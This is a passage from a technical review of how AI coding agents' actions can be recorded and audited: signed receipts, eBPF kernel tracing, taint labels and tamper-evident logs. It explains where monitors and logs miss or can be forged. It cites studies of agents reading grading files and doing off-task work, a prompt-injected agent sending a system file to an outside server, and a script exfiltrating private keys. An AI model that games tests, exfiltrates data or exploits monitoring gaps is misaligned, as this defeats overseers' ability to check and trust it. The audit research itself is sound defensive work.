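To prove that the record came before the action, someone outside the operator's control must already have a hash of the record when the action happens. A timestamping authority could provide this, which Sharif estimates would add 50 to 200 milliseconds per record. The auditor would still need the time of the action from another source, such as the service's log. Sending the record along with the call would add less delay. Signet already attaches its signed receipt to each request, and a service that kept the receipt would have evidence that the receipt existed before the service acted. MCP servers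 currently ignore the extra field that contains it.

Sharif's draft also contradicts itself about who signs. For agents above the two lowest trust levels, it recommends an independent recorder that signs with its own key. But its verification procedure checks signatures against the agent's public key, so records signed by a gateway acting as the recorder would fail. The worked example doesn't resolve the contradiction, because none of its six records has a signature.

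The flaw in AIVS is more serious. Each row of its log includes the action's inputs and outputs, but the row's hash covers only these fields:

```
SHA-256(row_id : session_id : action_type : tool_name : cost : timestamp : prev_hash)
```

If the log contained the command that sent the configuration file to 203.0.113.7, the operator could replace it with `npm test` without changing the hash, and the chain and signature would still verify. The format can't detect changes to an action's inputs and outputs, which an auditor cares about most, although Stone's draft presents any modified action as detectable. Adding the inputs and outputs to the hash would fix this.

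An AIVS archive also contains the public key and the verification program, both supplied by the party under audit. Stone acknowledges that nobody vouches for the key. The auditor should get both from another source, since a dishonest operator could include a program that approves everything.

None of the three is a standard. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and the IETF's document tracker lists both Farley's and Sharif's as individual drafts that no IETF group has adopted. AIVS is an individual submission too. Drafts expire after six months unless renewed, so the March version of AIVS would have lapsed in September 2026.

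In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF in May to consider a working group on auditing agents across organisations. The request has supporters from Ericsson and Microsoft, and covers a shared data model for audit records and a way to pass audit information between services. In the related architecture draft, on the IETF's tracker, several parties generate their own records, which would suit an auditor better than a single log from the operator.

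### The service that receives the call

Figuera's protocol, Sello, has the service sign. It is for an owner whose agent runs on somebody else's machines, as the employer's would if the employer rented the coding agent from a vendor. The vendor is then the operator, and the employer wants a record that the vendor can't alter. The protocol works as follows:

1. The employer creates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one. The issuer of the agent's authorization token puts the public key into the token, with a list of acceptable transparency logs, and signs the token.
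2. The agent shows the token to the code-hosting service when it requests the pull request. The service verifies the issuer's signature and takes the employer's public key from the token. If the agent or the vendor had substituted another key, the signature would no longer verify.
3. The service opens the pull request, or refuses to, and writes a receipt. It encrypts the receipt to the employer's key and signs the result with its own key.
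4. The service submits the signed receipt to one of the logs, which returns an inclusion proof. It can do this in the background, after it has answered the agent.
5. Later, the employer hashes the token and asks the logs for every receipt filed under that hash. For each one, the employer checks the inclusion proof, looks up the service's public key in a registry, verifies the signature and decrypts the contents.

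The vendor takes no part in the last three steps, apart from passing on the agent's call. With invented values, the receipt for the pull request might look like this:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `alg` | EdDSA | The type of signature |
| `kid` | `codehost-07` | Which service key signed |
| `sello_version` | 0.1.0 | The protocol version |
| `sello_token_ref` | `5d20...` | Hash of the agent's token, used for searching |
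| `sello_log_url` | `https://log1.example.com` | The log that holds the receipt |
| `agent-identifier` | `agent-5d20` | A name derived from the token's hash |
| `action-type` | `tools/call` | The kind of request |
| `action-input-hash` | `c81e...` | Hash of the request |
| `action-output-hash` | `02fa...` | Hash of the service's answer |
| `result-status` | success | Success, error or denied |
| `timestamp` | `2026-03-04T11:20:06Z` | The time by the service's clock |

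Anyone can read the first five fields in the log, but only the employer can decrypt the other six. The service may add its own fields to those six.

The receipt contains only hashes, not the title of the pull request or the changed files. It may not name the tool, because `tools/call` is MCP's term for any tool call. The employer needs the vendor's log to find out what the agent asked for, and can then hash the logged request and compare the result with the hash in the receipt. If the hashes match, the vendor's log contains the request that the service received. If they don't, the vendor or the service has recorded something false, or they have formatted the same request differently.

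The protection against the vendor depends on who issues the tokens. If the vendor runs the authorization server, it can issue the agent a second token with a different encryption key. The service would then file its receipts under a hash the employer has never seen and encrypt them to a key the employer doesn't have. An authorization server outside the vendor's control prevents this, as it does for grants. The employer must also keep a copy or hash of every token the agent has used, because it needs the hash to search for the receipts.

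Encryption leaves some fields readable, and these reveal which services a token has been used with and how often. Anyone holding the token, including every service the agent has shown it to, can look up this list. Figuera requires tokens to contain at least 128 random bits so that outsiders can't guess them.

Encrypting receipts to the owner also causes a problem when the owner is being audited. If the employer runs the agent itself, an outside auditor can count the receipts for a token but can't read them. The employer could hand over its private key, but this would expose every receipt ever encrypted to that key. Figuera suggests a later version, which nobody has built yet, in which services encrypt each receipt to a regulator as well.

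### When a service's key is stolen

Someone who steals the service's signing key can forge receipts and backdate them to before the theft. Sello therefore checks whether the key was valid when the log accepted the entry, rather than on the date in the receipt.

Suppose a thief steals the key on 1 June and the service revokes it from 10 June. On 12 June, the thief signs a receipt dated 20 May and submits it to the log. The log timestamps it 12 June, after the revocation, so the employer rejects it. Genuine receipts that reached the log before 10 June remain valid.

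But a forgery that reaches the log on 5 June also passes. The service could backdate the revocation to 1 June, but that would invalidate its own genuine receipts from those nine days. A genuine receipt can also fail if the service signs it on 9 June and the background submission doesn't reach the log until 11 June. Owners may keep a copy of the key registry for up to 24 hours, so some will accept a revoked key for another day.

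The service can also misuse its own key by signing a receipt for a call that never happened or signing two receipts for one call. Sello treats receipts as duplicates if they have the same key, token, type of action, input and output, and fall within the same second. This catches simple copies, but it would also count two real, identical calls within one second as one, unless the output includes something unique, such as a transaction number.

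### What Sello costs

Figuera timed the cryptography on an Apple M2 laptop, in ten runs of 1,000 receipts. The service took a median of 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt, and the owner took 0.28 milliseconds to verify one. The slowest 1% of receipts took at least about 1.5 milliseconds to create. At these speeds, a service handling 1,000 calls per second would use almost half of one processor core for receipts, and an owner could check 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds.

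A receipt is 467 bytes long. The readable header takes up 112 bytes and the encrypted part 282, and most of the rest is the signature.

The test used a mock log inside the same program, so the timings exclude network delays and the time a real transparency log would take. The mock log's proof was 253 bytes, less than half the size of a proof from a real log of a million records. A slow log wouldn't delay the agent, because the service can submit receipts in the background, but somebody would have to pay to run the log. No one else appears to have repeated the measurements, although they are about what one would expect from standard cryptography.

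Figuera also compares Sello with seven other systems on four properties: the receiving service signs, only the owner can decrypt, the receipts go into a public log, and the owner can find them there. Only Sello has all four, as expected, because Figuera chose the properties to describe Sello. One score also looks wrong. The table marks Signet as lacking the first property, but according to the paper's text, Signet added server signatures in version 0.4.

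### Why would a service sign?

Figuera reports that no service has adopted Sello as of 2026, because services have no reason to issue receipts. Operator-side receipts spread more easily because one party can install them alone. Farley lists eleven implementations of Acta, but eight come from Farley's own projects and the other three don't issue receipts. Farley also lists more than 10,000 downloads a month, though downloads don't show how many people use the software.

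A service has some good reasons to refuse to sign. It would have to protect another key and answer for anything a thief signed with it. Competitors could estimate its traffic from the public log. If the service lost a customer's pull request, a signed "success" would also be evidence against it, and harder to dispute than an unsigned internal log.

Figuera suggests three things that might change this: a legal requirement, payment systems that settle only calls with receipts, and customers who pay more for services that sign. Payment systems look the most promising, because merchants and payment companies already return signed receipts under AP2 so that they can resolve the disputes they expect about money. Customers paying extra seems the least likely, at least until a missing receipt has decided a few disputes.

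Services might be more willing to sign if they got something in return. A Sello receipt helps the employer against the vendor, but it does little for the service in a dispute with the employer, because the service wrote it. A request signed by the agent, like the one Signet attaches to each call, would protect the service better. If the agent signed the request and the service signed the answer, each side would have evidence that it couldn't have made up by itself. Signet's later versions move toward this, though by Figuera's account they have no public log, so the operator could still discard receipts it didn't like.

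Sello can be useful without universal adoption. If only the code-hosting service and the mail provider signed, the employer could check many of the actions most likely to cause harm. A customer with enough bargaining power could also require receipts by contract, or settle for the right to get the service's ordinary log directly. That log would be weaker evidence, since the service could edit it later, but it would still come from someone other than the operator.

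For much of what a coding agent does, though, no service is in a position to sign the record. `npm test` runs entirely on the operator's server. `npm update` contacts the package registry, but the package manager makes the request and doesn't present the agent's token. The machine at 203.0.113.7 received a connection, but whoever controls it is unlikely to sign a record of it. Evidence about these actions has to come from the computer where they ran.

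## How are system calls traced back to the tool call that caused them?

In the constructed case, the harness's log has one entry for `npm update && npm test`, but the kernel handled thousands of system calls while that command ran. The kernel's record of the `connect` call to 203.0.113.7 would contain a process number, a destination and a time, but nothing linking the call to the command.

Sysdig, a security company, says there are about seven processes in the kernel for every action in an agent's log, according to Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents*. Sysdig sells a product that records both, and the article doesn't explain how the company arrived at the number. What the processes do matters more than how many there are. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that runs a helper script, which reads the user's private keys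 and uploads them. The agent's log would contain the command that ran the script, but not the files the script read or the hosts it contacted.

Bühler and colleagues ran the Codex harness on 77 tasks, three times each, and recorded its system calls and network traffic from outside the agent. They then looked at the tasks where all three runs had passed their tests. In 18% of these cases the agent had done things unrelated to the task, and in 7% it had read the files used for grading, but neither behavior was visible in the test results.

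A monitor that intercepts tool calls has the same gap. Prempti, an experimental tool from the developers of the security monitor Falco, checks each of Claude Code's tool calls against a policy before it runs. The CNCF, the foundation that hosts Falco, explains in a post that if an agent compiles a program and runs it, Prempti detects the two commands but not what the program does. The CNCF recommends Falco's kernel instrumentation for monitoring the program itself.

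### Recording events with eBPF

Most recent recorders use eBPF, a Linux feature that lets an administrator attach small programs to events in the kernel, such as a process starting or a file opening. Before loading a program, the kernel checks that it will finish and access only permitted memory. The program then runs every time the event occurs and can write a short record to a buffer, which an ordinary program empties. The agent needs no changes, and its harness can't omit events from this record as it can from its own log.

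A program attached to the start of a system call can record what a process requested, but not whether the kernel allowed it. If a security rule on the server blocked the connection to 203.0.113.7, the record made at the start would look the same as one for a successful connection. Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* that blocked attempts are worth recording, but that a graph of causes must contain only operations that happened.

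Most kinds of eBPF program have to attach twice, at the start and the end of an operation. One kind attaches to the kernel's security checks and needs only one attachment, because it can run after all the other checks have approved the operation. When Houssel and colleagues wrote 50,000 files, this kind added 7.3% to processor time, compared with 10.0% for the alternative with the lowest overhead at the same place in the kernel. For network connections and new processes, both added about 2% or less. Programs attached to the security checks also read an operation's details after the kernel has copied them, so the record is more likely to match what the kernel acted on. An approved operation can still fail, for example if a remote machine never responds to a connection that the kernel allowed.

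eBPF can also read what passes between the harness and the model. This traffic is encrypted, so a recorder on the network sees only its size and destination. Before encryption, however, the harness usually hands the text to a library such as OpenSSL, whose function `SSL_write` encrypts outgoing data and whose function `SSL_read` returns decrypted data. An eBPF program attached to these two functions can copy the request before encryption and the reply after decryption. *AgentSight* and a newer system, AgentLoupe, both work this way.

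The copy doesn't depend on the harness logging accurately, so it would have contained the model replies that Dai and colleagues made aider leave out of its record. It doesn't include anything the provider adds on its own servers, such as a further system message. It can also be incomplete, because AgentLoupe captures at most about 128 KiB of each piece of traffic. A coding agent that resends a long conversation with every request could exceed that limit, though AgentLoupe marks anything it cuts. The recorder also stores the user's words and code, so its files are as sensitive as the harness's log.

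### Process ancestry

With both kinds of record in hand, an auditor still has to connect them. The simplest way is to follow the processes. On Linux, one process starts another, so a recorder that logs every start can draw a family tree. With invented process numbers, the tree for the constructed case might be:

```
harness                                  3000
  sh -c "npm update && npm test"         4100
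    npm update                           4101
      node postinstall.js                4127   connect 203.0.113.7
    npm test                             4190
```

If the harness recorded that it started process 4100 for this tool call, the auditor can trace the connection back to the call through the process tree. The connection's position in the tree also distinguishes between explanations that looked identical from outside. Here, an installation script that came with an updated package opened the connection. If a test had called a live service, the connection would appear under `npm test`. If an unrelated program had opened it, the harness would not appear above it in the tree. If the model had written the address into a command, the address would appear in that command's arguments.

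The logging system has to record the process tree as processes start, because looking up the ancestry later can produce the wrong answer. When a parent exits before its child, Linux gives the child a new parent. Linux also reuses process IDs, so each record needs the process's start time as well as its ID.

Process ancestry is less precise with some harnesses. Terminus-2, an agent harness used on coding benchmarks, types its commands into an interactive shell. If that shell stays open between tool calls, all the processes those calls start descend from it, so the auditor has to tell the calls apart by time.

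Process ancestry cannot link a system call to its tool call when the process making the system call does not descend from the harness. For example, an agent may leave a file that a scheduled job picks up, or send a request to a service that was already running.

### Matching by time and text

Besides tracing process ancestry, AgentSight looks for system activity within 100 to 500 milliseconds after a model's reply and compares file names, web addresses and commands in the reply with the arguments of later system calls. A second language model then reads the combined trace and explains anything that looks suspicious.

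Suppose the model's reply in the constructed case arrives at 11:20:05.0 and the shell starts a tenth of a second later. The shell falls within the time window, and its argument matches the command in the reply. The connection comes 40 seconds later, when the package installs. By then the time window has closed, and the address never appeared in the reply, so only the process tree links the connection to the tool call. For slow commands like this one, timing and matching text help mainly with the first process.

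In AgentSight's main test, a coding agent had to download and build a C project. The project's instructions led it to a web page with a hidden prompt, which made the agent send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight merged 521 events into 37, and the second model concluded that the agent's actions didn't fit its task. Closeness in time and similar text make a link likely but not certain, so the paper's claim that the three clues together establish causes "definitively" is too strong. The paper also gives no rate of wrong or missed links. The second model's verdict is best used as a lead to investigate, since Bühler and colleagues warn that hostile text in a tool's output can mislead a model that reads it as part of a trace.

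Text matching also assumes that the command reaches the shell as the model wrote it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, checked this on 47,828 shell calls that six developers' agents had made on Windows. They focused on calls with easily garbled features, which for Bash were blocks of embedded text, doubled backslashes or a length of at least 1,000 characters. Claude Code's Bash tool changed 12.0% of the 7,491 such calls it handled before they reached the shell. When the change affected backslashes, the wrong action ran with no reported error 80.7% of the time.

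Command delivery was much more reliable on Linux, where harnesses that passed the command to the shell as a single argument left it unchanged in all of roughly 167,000 calls. Some harnesses that escaped, split or typed the command did alter it. An auditor who finds that the executed command differs from the model's text therefore can't assume that somebody tampered with it. The auditor needs both the model's text and the kernel's record of the arguments, because neither shows the change on its own.

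### Labels on files and processes

AgentLoupe, which Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, presented in the autumn of 2026, attaches a label to the things an agent touches. When the harness sends the model a new, independent prompt, AgentLoupe gives the sending thread a fresh number, which identifies a chain of events. The number then spreads by fixed rules:

| Event | Effect on the label |
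|---|---|
| A labelled process starts another | The new process inherits the label |
| A labelled process writes a file | The file gets the label |
| A process opens a labelled file | The process gets the label |
| A process runs a labelled file as a program | The process gets the label |
| A labelled process connects or sends data through a socket (an endpoint for communication) | AgentLoupe stores the label with the socket, and a process that receives the data gets it |

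AgentLoupe keeps the labels in tables in kernel memory. A file's label belongs to its inode, the kernel's internal record of the file, so renaming the file doesn't remove the label. Every event AgentLoupe logs includes the number of its chain.

Bao and colleagues tested this on a scheduled job. A user asked the agent to install a job that would run every hour, and the job's script opened a remote-control connection. With an invented chain number, the labels move as follows:

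1. The harness sends the user's request to the model, and AgentLoupe assigns chain 41 to the harness's thread.
2. The harness starts a shell for the resulting tool call. The shell inherits 41.
3. The shell writes the script and a line in the schedule file. Both files now have label 41.
4. The agent finishes and its processes exit. The files keep their labels.
5. An hour later `cron`, the system's scheduler, opens the schedule file and gets label 41.
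6. `cron` starts a new shell, which inherits 41 and runs the labelled script.
7. The script opens its connection. AgentLoupe logs the connection under chain 41, together with the original request.

Tracing process ancestry fails at step 5. `cron` started when the machine did, so following parent processes back from the connection leads to `cron` and then to the system's first process, not to the agent. The hour's delay is also thousands of times longer than AgentSight's window. Text matching might link the address in the new connection to a similar one in an old model reply, but AgentSight wouldn't compare them because it discards events from processes outside the agent's tree.

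Bao and colleagues argued this from AgentSight's design and didn't run AgentSight on the same case. The argument is convincing because AgentSight's description rules out both the process and the delay, but it doesn't show how the two systems compare on ordinary work.

The second case spanned two sessions. In the first, the agent wrote an instruction into `AGENTS.md`, a file of standing guidance that coding agents read when they start. In the second, a user made an ordinary request and the agent ran the command the file prescribed. AgentLoupe could link the two sessions because the file still had the first session's label. The scheduled job produced 165 log entries, and the altered guidance file produced 126.

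AgentLoupe also passes each trace to a language model for a risk rating. The model rated both cases threat level 5, with self-reported confidences of 0.95 and 0.90. Two cases are too few to show how often its ratings would be right.

The label identifies the request that led to a connection, but not the specific tool call. AgentLoupe starts a chain at an independent prompt, and in the scheduled-job case a single chain covered five exchanges with the model. A coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls in response to one request, and all of them could have the same label. To find the right call, the auditor has to follow the chain's records backwards from the connection to the script, then to the shell that wrote the script, and then to the harness.

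### What AgentLoupe costs

Bao and colleagues timed Claude Code on three tasks, with five runs of each:

| Task | No recorder | AgentSight | AgentLoupe without label spreading | Full AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 167.1 s | +4.5% | +1.7% | +4.5% |
| Writing a program | 100.4 s | +2.5% | +3.1% | +8.0% |
| Compiling source code | 23.0 s | +1.7% | −0.1% | +7.7% |

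The difference between the last two columns is the time added by spreading labels, which is 3 to 8% of the original running time. The percentage was highest for compilation, which opens and writes many files in a short time.

These figures are averages of five runs, and the paper doesn't report how much the runs varied. Compilation ran slightly faster with a recorder than without one, which suggests that differences of a percentage point or two mean little. AgentSight's own evaluation, with three runs per task and an older version of Claude Code, gave overheads of 3.4%, 4.9% and 0.4% on similar tasks. An operator would probably tolerate any of these overheads, because agents spend so long waiting for the model.

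An auditor most needs to know how often the labels are wrong, but Bao and colleagues didn't measure how many false links AgentLoupe creates or how many real ones it misses. They list both as future work. Measuring them would require test runs in which the true chain is known beforehand.

### A single mark for the whole agent

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, describe a narrower system. Agent-Warden doesn't read prompts or number chains. It gives each process and file one bit, which is 1 if the process or file has a connection with the monitored agent and 0 otherwise. An event with a source and a target updates the bit like this:

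```
mark(target) = mark(target) OR mark(source)
```

Four kinds of event pass the mark on. A marked process passes it to any process it starts and any file it writes. A marked file passes it to any process that reads it. When a marked process exits, its parent gets the mark. Renaming a file leaves its mark in place. Agent-Warden waits until the kernel reports that a read or write has transferred some data, so failed attempts don't pass the mark on.

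Under the fourth rule, a short-lived helper passes its mark on exit to the program that started it. In the team's test, an agent's script wrote a temporary file and renamed it. An unrelated monitoring script then started `cat`, a small program that prints files, to read it, and `cat` got the mark from the file. Agent-Warden doesn't follow the channel through which a script usually collects a command's output, so without the rule the chain would have stopped at `cat`. Because `cat` passed its mark to the monitoring script, Agent-Warden could also connect the agent with the log that this script wrote afterwards.

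Langfuse, which records what an instrumented application reports about itself, recorded nothing after the agent's script. Agent-Warden reconstructed the full chain in all 120 runs, 30 for each combination of its two ways of storing marks and two kinds of processor. Every run used the same prepared script, and the team checked the results against a graph they had drawn in advance. The test confirms that the rules work as programmed, but it did not measure the false links that would turn up on a busy server with other users.

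Overhead on an ordinary desktop processor averaged 0.2% with one storage method and 1.1% with the other, but the variation between rounds was larger than the overhead. On a slower ARM processor, overhead averaged 3.5% with both methods. These figures aren't comparable with AgentLoupe's, because the workload was a loop of process starts and file operations with no model involved.

One of the storage methods keeps a table of marks indexed by process number. The other attaches the mark to the kernel's data about a process or file, so the mark is removed automatically when the kernel discards that data. But the kernel can discard its data about a file while the file is still on disk, for instance when memory runs short. A restart also clears the marks. A job scheduled for next month may therefore run after its mark is gone, and the auditor would have to connect the job's run to its scheduling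 using saved records of which process wrote the file and which later read it.

### When everything appears connected

Kernel records don't show what a process did with the data it read. If a script reads `a.txt` and then writes `b.txt`, the second file may contain a copy of the first or have nothing to do with it. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) points out that system calls alone are not, in general, enough to reconstruct the exact flow of data. Its system, like the others, assumes that there was a flow, to avoid missing real leaks at the risk of false alarms.

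For a long-running process, this assumption produces an enormous number of links. A program that reads 200 files and then writes 50 others has 10,000 possible connections between them, of which a few dozen may be real. Security researchers call this dependency explosion. *HADES* (2024) defines it as treating every input to a long-running process as a cause of everything the process produces later. *ProGQL* (2025) attributes the problem to existing methods inferring dependencies mainly from the order of events.

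Labels make attribution errors worse, because each wrong link passes the label on. In AgentLoupe's own example, `cron` gets label 41 when it opens the labelled schedule file. Applied literally, the rules would then give that label to every job `cron` starts afterwards, including a nightly backup that existed long before the agent. The paper doesn't discuss this case.

Agent-Warden's exit rule can cause a similar problem. The rule passes marks from child to parent, and when the original parent has already exited, the mark may pass to the system's service manager. Everything the service manager starts later would then inherit it. Cui and colleagues acknowledge both the false links and the misdirected marks, and leave fixing them to later versions.

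Dependency explosion has older remedies. *After the Breach* (2024) describes the traditional one as dividing a program's run into units and linking each output only to inputs in the same unit. In *ProPatrol* (2018), a unit might be one email the user is reading or one website open in the browser. Another remedy is to remove labels after a set time or number of steps, as *Marlin* (2024) does.

AgentLoupe uses versions of both and traces actions by prompt. If a harness reads a labelled file and then receives a new request from the user, AgentLoupe starts a new chain and records the old chain's number, which links the two without merging them. Two other rules stop an older label from replacing a newer one and keep labels from passing between sessions. AgentLoupe still logs the transfers it refuses, so an auditor can follow the instruction in `AGENTS.md` from one session to the next. Users can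 also set an expiry time or exclude files that cause too much noise.

AgentSight avoids most of the problem by ignoring everything outside the agent's process tree, but this means it misses scheduled jobs entirely. Agent-Warden tracks only processes and regular files, and marks only those with a recorded path from the agent. Its marks don't expire, and because there is only one kind, it can't distinguish today's task from last week's.

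Each of these limits removes some false links but also misses some real ones. A label that expires after a day keeps the nightly backup out of next week's chains, but it also misses a job that the agent scheduled for the weekend. *Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance* (2018) notes that a missing event can hide an important flow of information, and that a wrong link can implicate an innocent process.

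False links are usually less of a problem for an auditor than missed links, which leave nothing to examine, as long as there aren't too many false links to check. The auditor can open the script that `cron` ran and compare it with the text in the model's reply. If they match, the link no longer depends on the label. But an operator could fairly object to an accusation based only on a label.

Recorders also miss links by dropping events when too many arrive at once. Houssel and colleagues tested five recording systems with bursts of 50,000 connections, files or processes. The four that built a graph as they went lost 90 to 100% of the events in most of the tests. The fifth, eAudit, wrote out a plain stream of system calls and lost none. The comparison didn't include AgentSight, AgentLoupe or Agent-Warden, but its workloads are relevant to coding agents, which can write tens of thousands of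 files when updating a large project's packages. A recorder should at least count the events it drops, so that an auditor knows where a chain may have gaps.

### Effects beyond the kernel

When the agent asks the code-hosting service to open a pull request, the agent's kernel handles an outgoing connection and some encrypted bytes. If the recorder also reads the data passing through the encryption library, it may capture the text of the request and the response. Only the service's own records can show whether it opened the pull request and what that triggered on its machines. Similarly, when the model provider runs a web search on its servers, only the provider's records can show what happened there.

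Some effects can't be traced even on the same machine. Sistla and colleagues note that they can't track the internal state of databases and background services in detail. Suppose the agent writes a wrong price into a database and a billing program reads it the next day. The kernel's records would show that both programs contacted the database, but not that the billing program read the price the agent wrote. That link would have to come from the database's own log.

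The kernel also doesn't record why a program did something. A package's installation script may have contacted 203.0.113.7 to download a file or to send information about the machine it was running on. The process tree identifies the script, but someone has to read the script to find out which it did.

### None of these records is signed

As far as their papers describe, AgentSight, AgentLoupe and Agent-Warden don't sign their output. AgentLoupe writes its records as text and loads them into an ordinary database. Sysdig advertises "immutable records", but Help Net Security describes no signature or outside witness to support that claim. All of these tools are designed to catch a misbehaving agent, so they rely on the people who run the machine being trustworthy. An administrator could edit the records or stop the recorder.

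A recorder that did sign could sign either its links or the raw events. The recorder infers a link between a connection and a prompt from its rules, and it could sign a mistaken link as easily as a correct one. If it signs the raw events, an auditor can reapply the rules, change the expiry time, or leave out `cron`, and check whether the connection still traces back to the prompt. AgentLoupe's and Agent-Warden's rules are fixed enough to allow this. AgentSight's final step, in which a language model interprets the trace, might give a different answer when repeated.

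## How can an auditor know that the recorder was intact?

Suppose the employer in the constructed case installs a kernel recorder and gives it a signing key. The recorder logs the connection to 203.0.113.7 and signs the record. An administrator who wants to hide the connection can stop the recorder before the agent starts, or replace it with a copy that skips this address. They can also read the key from the machine's memory and sign a log that omits the connection, or change the events before they reach the recorder. In every case the signatures verify, because a valid signature shows only that someone used the key.

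An extra check is little help if it runs on the same machine. The documentation of *cMCP*, an open-source gateway for agents' tool calls, describes an administrator who replaces an approved policy file with a different one. The program that should detect the swap by comparing the file's hash runs under an operating system that the administrator controls.

Software alone can protect a log against an intruder who gains administrator rights after recording begins, but protecting it against an operator who had those rights from the start requires hardware support or the involvement of another organisation.

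### The gap between an event and its signature

Most kernel recorders put each record in a queue in memory and write it to disk a little later. A break-in also consists of system calls, so the recorder logs it. But if the break-in succeeds while those records are still in the queue, the intruder can edit them before anything protects them. eAudit, the recorder that lost no events in the tests by Houssel and colleagues, empties its queue about eight times a second under load, which still gives an intruder's program up to about an eighth of a second to edit the records.

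Some systems close the gap with special hardware. HardLog sends critical system calls to a separate circuit board as they happen. This slows a busy machine because the system waits for each record to reach storage. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025; a different team from the one behind the email case) describes a software alternative called Nitro. Nitro uses eBPF to sign each record inside the kernel as the event occurs, and stores the record later. The design relies on this quick signing step finishing before the intruder gains control.

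For each record, Nitro computes:

```
T_i     = T_(i-1) XOR MAC(K_i, record_i)    the running tag
X_i     = T_i XOR F(S_i, 2)                 an encrypted copy of the tag
K_(i+1) = F(S_i, 1)                         the next key
S_(i+1) = F(S_i, 0)                         the next secret state
```

`XOR` combines two values bit by bit, and `F` is a keyed function whose output looks random to anyone without the key. Nitro overwrites the old key and state after every record but only occasionally saves an encrypted tag to disk.

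Nitro erases its keys, as Schneier and Kelsey's scheme does, so an intruder can't alter earlier records. The intruder could still try the truncation attack that Ma and Tsudik described, which deletes records from the end of the log. To delete the last 100 of 500 records unnoticed, the intruder would need the old running tag, `T_400`. An earlier system, KennyLoggings, stored its tags unencrypted beside the log, where an intruder could copy one. Nitro's saved tags are encrypted with a value the intruder can't recompute, so they can't be used for this attack.

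The saved tags also help an auditor find the damage. The auditor starts from the same initial secret as the recorder and recomputes every tag. If the saved tag at record 300 matches and the one at record 400 doesn't, the first 300 records are still good evidence. QuickLog2, another earlier system, keeps one tag for the whole log, so a single altered record discredits every record in it.

### What signing costs under load

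Zhao and colleagues measured how many records each system lost under seven demanding workloads on a virtual machine with 36 logical cores, with 30 runs of each:

| Recorder | Signs records? | Simulated mail server | Compiling the Linux kernel | Worst of the seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | Yes | 93.92% | 30.92% | 98.03% |
| eAudit with Nitro's signing method added | Yes | 35.67% | 9.75% | 52.11% |
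| eAudit | No | 1.94% | 0.00% | 4.94% |
| Nitro | Yes | 0.37% | 0.00% | 2.17% |

QuickLog2 increased processor time by 15.9% to 895.1%. The paper reports that Nitro performed 10 to 25 times better under these workloads and 2 to 10 times better with everyday applications such as a web browser.

According to the paper's introduction, other systems lost 31 to 98% of their data, but this range describes only QuickLog2. The table's second row gives a more informative comparison, in which adding Nitro's signing method to eAudit raised its losses on the mail server from 1.94% to 35.67%. Losses rose because all the processor cores had to share one key and the recorder moved data too often. Nitro gives each core its own key and tag, and moves data less often.

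Even small losses can weaken a signed log. If a full buffer drops a record after the recorder has signed it, the running tag covers a record that the auditor never receives. Verification then fails even though nobody tampered with the log, and a dishonest operator can blame overload for a deliberate deletion.

A variant called Nitro-R reduces the load by not recording system calls that a process repeats with the same arguments within one second. This lowered overhead by a further 24% under the demanding workloads and 11% with everyday applications. But the auditor could no longer tell whether a process tried an address once or ten times in that second, so the team recommends plain Nitro where the integrity of the log matters more than the overhead.

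An intruder can destroy Nitro's records while they are still in memory, where they stay for up to about 1.2 seconds, or by wiping the disk. The machine therefore has to send copies to a trusted machine regularly. Like other schemes with evolving keys, Nitro offers little protection against the employer, who can copy the initial secret and use it to forge the log. The auditor also holds the secret and could do the same. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept a similar limit for Agent Flight Recorder, which can't guarantee that new records are true once someone controls the whole machine.

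### A recorder on the user's own computer

In *Right to History*, Zhang argues that people are entitled to a complete, verifiable record of everything an AI agent does on their own hardware. PunkGo, the recorder built on this principle, logs an agent's actions but not its system calls. It is an ordinary program that runs on top of the operating system, although Zhang calls it a "sovereignty kernel".

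The agent's software submits each action to PunkGo, which handles it in seven steps:

1. It checks that the agent has permission to act on the target.
2. It works out the action's price in "energy", a budget that limits how much each agent can do.
3. It reserves that amount.
4. It checks the format of the submission.
5. It charges the agent.
6. It adds the action to a hash tree.
7. It returns a receipt with the entry's hash and position.

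PunkGo records actions that other software runs. For a shell command, the agent's software runs it and then sends PunkGo hashes of the command and its output, along with the exit code. PunkGo checks the format of the hashes, but not whether they correspond to a real command or output. The agent's software could therefore run the command behind the stray connection and report `npm test` instead, or report nothing. Zhang acknowledges this and compares PunkGo to Certificate Transparency, whose logs record what an authority claims to have issued.

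Zhang argues that PunkGo has five properties: the log only grows, every action with permission and enough energy gets an entry, the root always matches the log, PunkGo commits no action outside an agent's permissions, and no energy balance falls below zero. The proofs are short arguments from the order of the steps, and no software has checked them. For instance, Zhang argues that the log can only grow because PunkGo has no operation for changing or deleting an entry. The argument assumes that nobody bypasses PunkGo and edits the database directly.

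The fourth property is weaker than it sounds because the agent's software carries out the actions, so PunkGo can refuse to record a forbidden action but can't prevent it. PunkGo doesn't log the refusal either, so the actions an auditor would most like to see leave no trace. Zhang defends the decision not to log refusals by arguing that every attempt uses energy, which discourages an agent from testing its limits. But according to the paper, PunkGo rejects a forbidden action at the first step, before reserving any energy.

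PunkGo passed a small test of each property. In one, Zhang altered the third of five entries directly in the database, and that entry's inclusion proof then failed. In another, Zhang submitted 20 actions, and PunkGo recorded the 15 permitted ones and none of the five forbidden ones. A separate verification program confirmed all ten inclusion proofs. These tests show that PunkGo follows its own rules, but they are too few to show how well it would withstand a determined attacker.

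PunkGo took a median of 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds to record an action and handled about 400 actions per second. Zhang measured this over five seconds with a new, nearly empty log. The program loads all the earlier hashes each time it adds an entry, so it slows down as the log grows. Zhang abandoned a test with 100,000 entries as impractical. An agent that takes 2,000 actions a day would reach that size in 50 days. Loading the hashes in smaller portions should fix the slowdown.

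To defend PunkGo against the machine's administrator, Zhang suggests running it inside protected hardware, but lists this as future work.

### A key that only the expected software can use

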